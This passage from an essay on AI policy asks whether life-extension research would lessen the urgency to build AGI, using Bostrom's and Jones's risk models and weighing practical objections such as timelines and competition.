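In both Bostrom's and Jones's models, much of the reason to accept the danger of AI is that people expect to die without it. If ordinary medicine could extend their lives, they would have less reason to hurry. Some people concerned about AI safety therefore argue that longevity research would reduce the pressure to build AGI quickly. AI developers and politicians who expected to live longer might be more willing to wait, and would have more to lose from a disaster.

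Suppose ordinary medicine halved the annual risk of death before launch, from 2.5% to 1.25%. In Bostrom's formula, if AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay would rise from 9.4 years to 15.3. The AI risk at launch would then fall from 19% to 10%, and a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch would rise from 64% to 74%.

In Jones's model with γ at 2, the acceptable risk is 29% when AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality. If medicine had already halved mortality without AI, the acceptable risk would be only about 4%, because AI would then offer little beyond faster growth.

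People might not have to wait for the treatments to arrive. Bostrom imagines that everyone became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten. He also considers medicine that reduces mortality to 0.07% a year by the time AGI is available. If people discount the future by 3% a year, this lengthens the best pause only modestly, because they still want AI's other benefits soon.

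Narrow AI could support this strategy by finding better measures of ageing and testing combinations of drugs. The strategy's advocates think a few extra years of life could let tens of millions more people survive until superintelligence arrives. That is plausible if the treatment reaches most of the world, since about 62 million people now die each year. Some campaigners also suggest exempting medical AI from any pause to make the pause more acceptable to the public. But methods developed for medical AI could also help people build general AI, so a broad exemption might undermine the pause.

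It is unclear how much life extension would change AI developers' behaviour. Many may work for money, prestige or the pleasure of discovery, and competition would push companies to hurry even if their staff expected to live to 120. Campaigning for life extension could also backfire by persuading more people that death is a problem AI could solve. And research labelled "longevity" may not lengthen lives more than ordinary work on cancer or heart disease.

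The strongest practical objection is that AGI may arrive too soon. The figures at the start of this section assume that the treatment is available today. If it took ten years to develop, it would not improve the chance of surviving a ten-year wait. It would add 13 percentage points instead of 21 to the chance of surviving 30 years, and 19 instead of 25 to the chance of surviving 60 years. New treatments for ageing would probably take at least ten years to test and reach most people. If AGI is less than a decade away, longevity research could therefore reduce the pressure to hurry only if early results convinced people that better treatments were coming.
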